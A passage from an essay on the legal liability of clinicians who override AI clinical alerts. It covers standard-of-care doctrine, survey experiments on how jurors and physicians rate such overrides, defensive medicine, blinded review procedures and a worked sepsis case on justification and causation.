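Courts judge an override by whether the clinician met the standard of care. American courts traditionally looked to custom, the care that physicians normally provide, but Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) note in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that some states now ask what a reasonable physician would do. English courts generally accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, if it withstands logical analysis.

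Customary practice is hard to establish for a new AI tool. A hospital's logs might show that 40 of 50 colleagues dismissed the same alert for similar patients, which would be good evidence of what doctors there normally do. It would be weaker evidence that they were right to dismiss it, since all 40 may have been tired of false alarms.

The AI's advice is one of the circumstances a competent clinician would take into account, but it doesn't set the standard of care. A doctor who rejects an unusual recommendation is usually providing standard care. But if the tool recommends standard care, a doctor who rejects it departs from both the advice and the standard, and needs a reason specific to the patient.

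Tobia and colleagues tested whether lay people see it this way. American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor received an AI recommendation for either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). For Germany, the physicians' ratings are more relevant than those of lay people, because German courts usually appoint an independent expert whose opinion often decides the case, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

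| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

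All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. Doctors who rejected nonstandard advice, and so provided standard care, were not clearly better protected than those who accepted it. This counts against the assumption that conventional treatment is always legally safer.

Tacconelli and colleagues present the American result as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Different samples may explain the fall, or people may have become less impressed by AI. Both papers used the same cancer case. The German physicians worked at academic hospitals and may have lacked the courtroom experience of a typical court expert.

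### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from blame. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, told Penn State. If jurors punish doctors for rejecting advice that turns out to be right, doctors may follow advice they believe is wrong. Patients would then face needless tests and anxiety, and everybody would pay more for healthcare.

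The treatment threshold shows how this could happen. Suppose a doctor fears the personal consequences of missing sepsis so much that they weigh slightly more with her than the benefit to the patient, say 10 units against 9. Her threshold becomes

1 / (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%

so she gives antibiotics to the patient whose risk is 8.4%, even though the harm of treating such patients outweighs the benefit on average. Her chart would show that she had followed the AI's advice, and nobody would be likely to question it.

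The experiments measured what jurors think, not what doctors do. Tobia and colleagues think the incentive to follow AI could be useful because it might encourage doctors to adopt good tools. They also point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. A doctor who is confident that the advice is wrong may therefore be legally safer rejecting it, even if jurors would judge her more harshly for doing so, because a patient who does well has little reason to sue.

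### Safeguards for reviewers

A hospital can reduce the effect of hindsight by controlling the order in which reviewers learn the facts:

1. A coordinator who won't vote prepares a file that ends at the moment of the override. It contains the as-known state of the patient's data, an image of the screen and whatever is known about the clinician's time and authority.
2. Each reviewer works alone, writes down the treatment threshold they consider reasonable and rates the override.
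3. The coordinator collects the ratings and then reveals what happened to the patient.
4. Reviewers may change a rating only by naming a fact that the clinician knew or could have found out at the time.

In the fourth step, reviewers can use the outcome to identify missing evidence, but they can't hold it against the clinician. If a reviewer learns of the stroke and then asks whether the doctor had seen a previous brain scan, the coordinator can check. A reviewer who can say only that the case now looks worse must leave the rating unchanged.

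The coordinator already knows the outcome, which may affect what they put in the file. A fixed list of fields, such as the minimum record proposed for the sepsis case, limits this effect. Reviewers may also guess that something went wrong, because hospitals rarely convene panels to review good decisions. The coordinator can make that guess less reliable by mixing in overrides that ended well and cases where the clinician accepted the advice. If only three files in ten ended badly, for example, a reviewer who assumed a bad outcome would usually be wrong.

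A hospital could measure its own panel's bias using the method of Caplan and colleagues. Half the reviewers would read a version of an old case in which the patient recovered, and the other half a version in which he died. If the ratings differ by anywhere near 30 points, the panel shouldn't know the outcome when it rates cases.

The full procedure takes time, so a hospital might reserve it for cases of serious harm and use a single blinded reviewer for the rest. Courts can't use all of it, because the jury has to know about the patient's injury, which is part of the claim. Expert witnesses can still give a first opinion before they learn the outcome. In a radiology case, a lawyer could have several radiologists read the disputed scan in a batch of ordinary ones, with the AI's marks displayed as they were on the day. If half of them also dismissed the flag, the jury could weigh that against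 how obvious the abnormality looks in hindsight.

### The three verdicts on the sepsis case

The doctor in the sepsis case dismissed an alert at 02:19 for a man with a fever and pain in his side, probably after examining him. The patient entered intensive care at 09:00. Suppose that his doctors then diagnosed sepsis from an infected kidney stone, and that he had received his first antibiotics at 08:00.

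The override was incorrect. The patient had sepsis, and he would have been better off with antibiotics at 02:19. The doctor was right to suspect a stone, but the alert was also correct.

Whether she was justified is harder to decide. She says that he was warm, alert and tender over one kidney. His alertness might lower the odds of sepsis, but tenderness over a kidney in a man with a fever could point to an infection. If 15.5% of patients with his score of 0.31 had sepsis and the panel accepts a 10% threshold, it could reasonably conclude that her findings left the risk above 10%. In that case, they didn't justify ruling out treatment, but they may have justified a short wait. The nurse had drawn blood at 02:05, and if the doctor knew that a lactate result was on its way, waiting 15 minutes for it would have added little risk for the patient.

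That justification no longer held once the lactate of 3.9 reached the record at 02:34. If a result that high triples the odds of sepsis, the risk rises to 35%, or to 22% if her bedside findings had already halved the odds. Anyone who knew the result should have treated him or called for help. Nobody has established when she learned of it, so the panel can't fairly blame her for the hours that followed. It can ask why the department had no reliable way of telling her.

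The panel must also consider that she may have closed the alert by reflex. A court may still excuse her if a competent doctor could have decided to wait, because it judges her conduct against a standard, not her reasoning. The hospital has more reason to care how she decided, since closing an alert by reflex could be indefensible with the next patient.

On causation, the panel has to compare what happened with what would have followed if she had accepted the alert. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that the opacity of AI makes it difficult to determine what caused an error. That is less of an obstacle here, because the panel doesn't need to know how the model reached 0.31. It needs to know how much difference earlier antibiotics would have made. If 80% of such patients need intensive care after a delay of more than five hours, and 60% need it even with prompt treatment,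 then the share of admissions due to the delay is

(80 − 60) / 80 = 25%

On those figures, the delay probably didn't cause his admission, so a claim that has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities would fail. Some American states allow compensation for the lost chance of a better outcome, so the claim might partly succeed there. The blood thinner case would meet the balance-of-probabilities standard, because a drug that prevents two in three strokes would probably have prevented that one.

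The dismissal also accounts for only part of the delay. If somebody had acted on the lactate at 02:34, the delay would have been about 15 minutes. The dismissal would have contributed to the whole delay if it silenced a second alert that the lactate would have triggered. But unless somebody had told the doctor that dismissing one alert could silence another, the fault would lie mainly with whoever designed or approved that setting.
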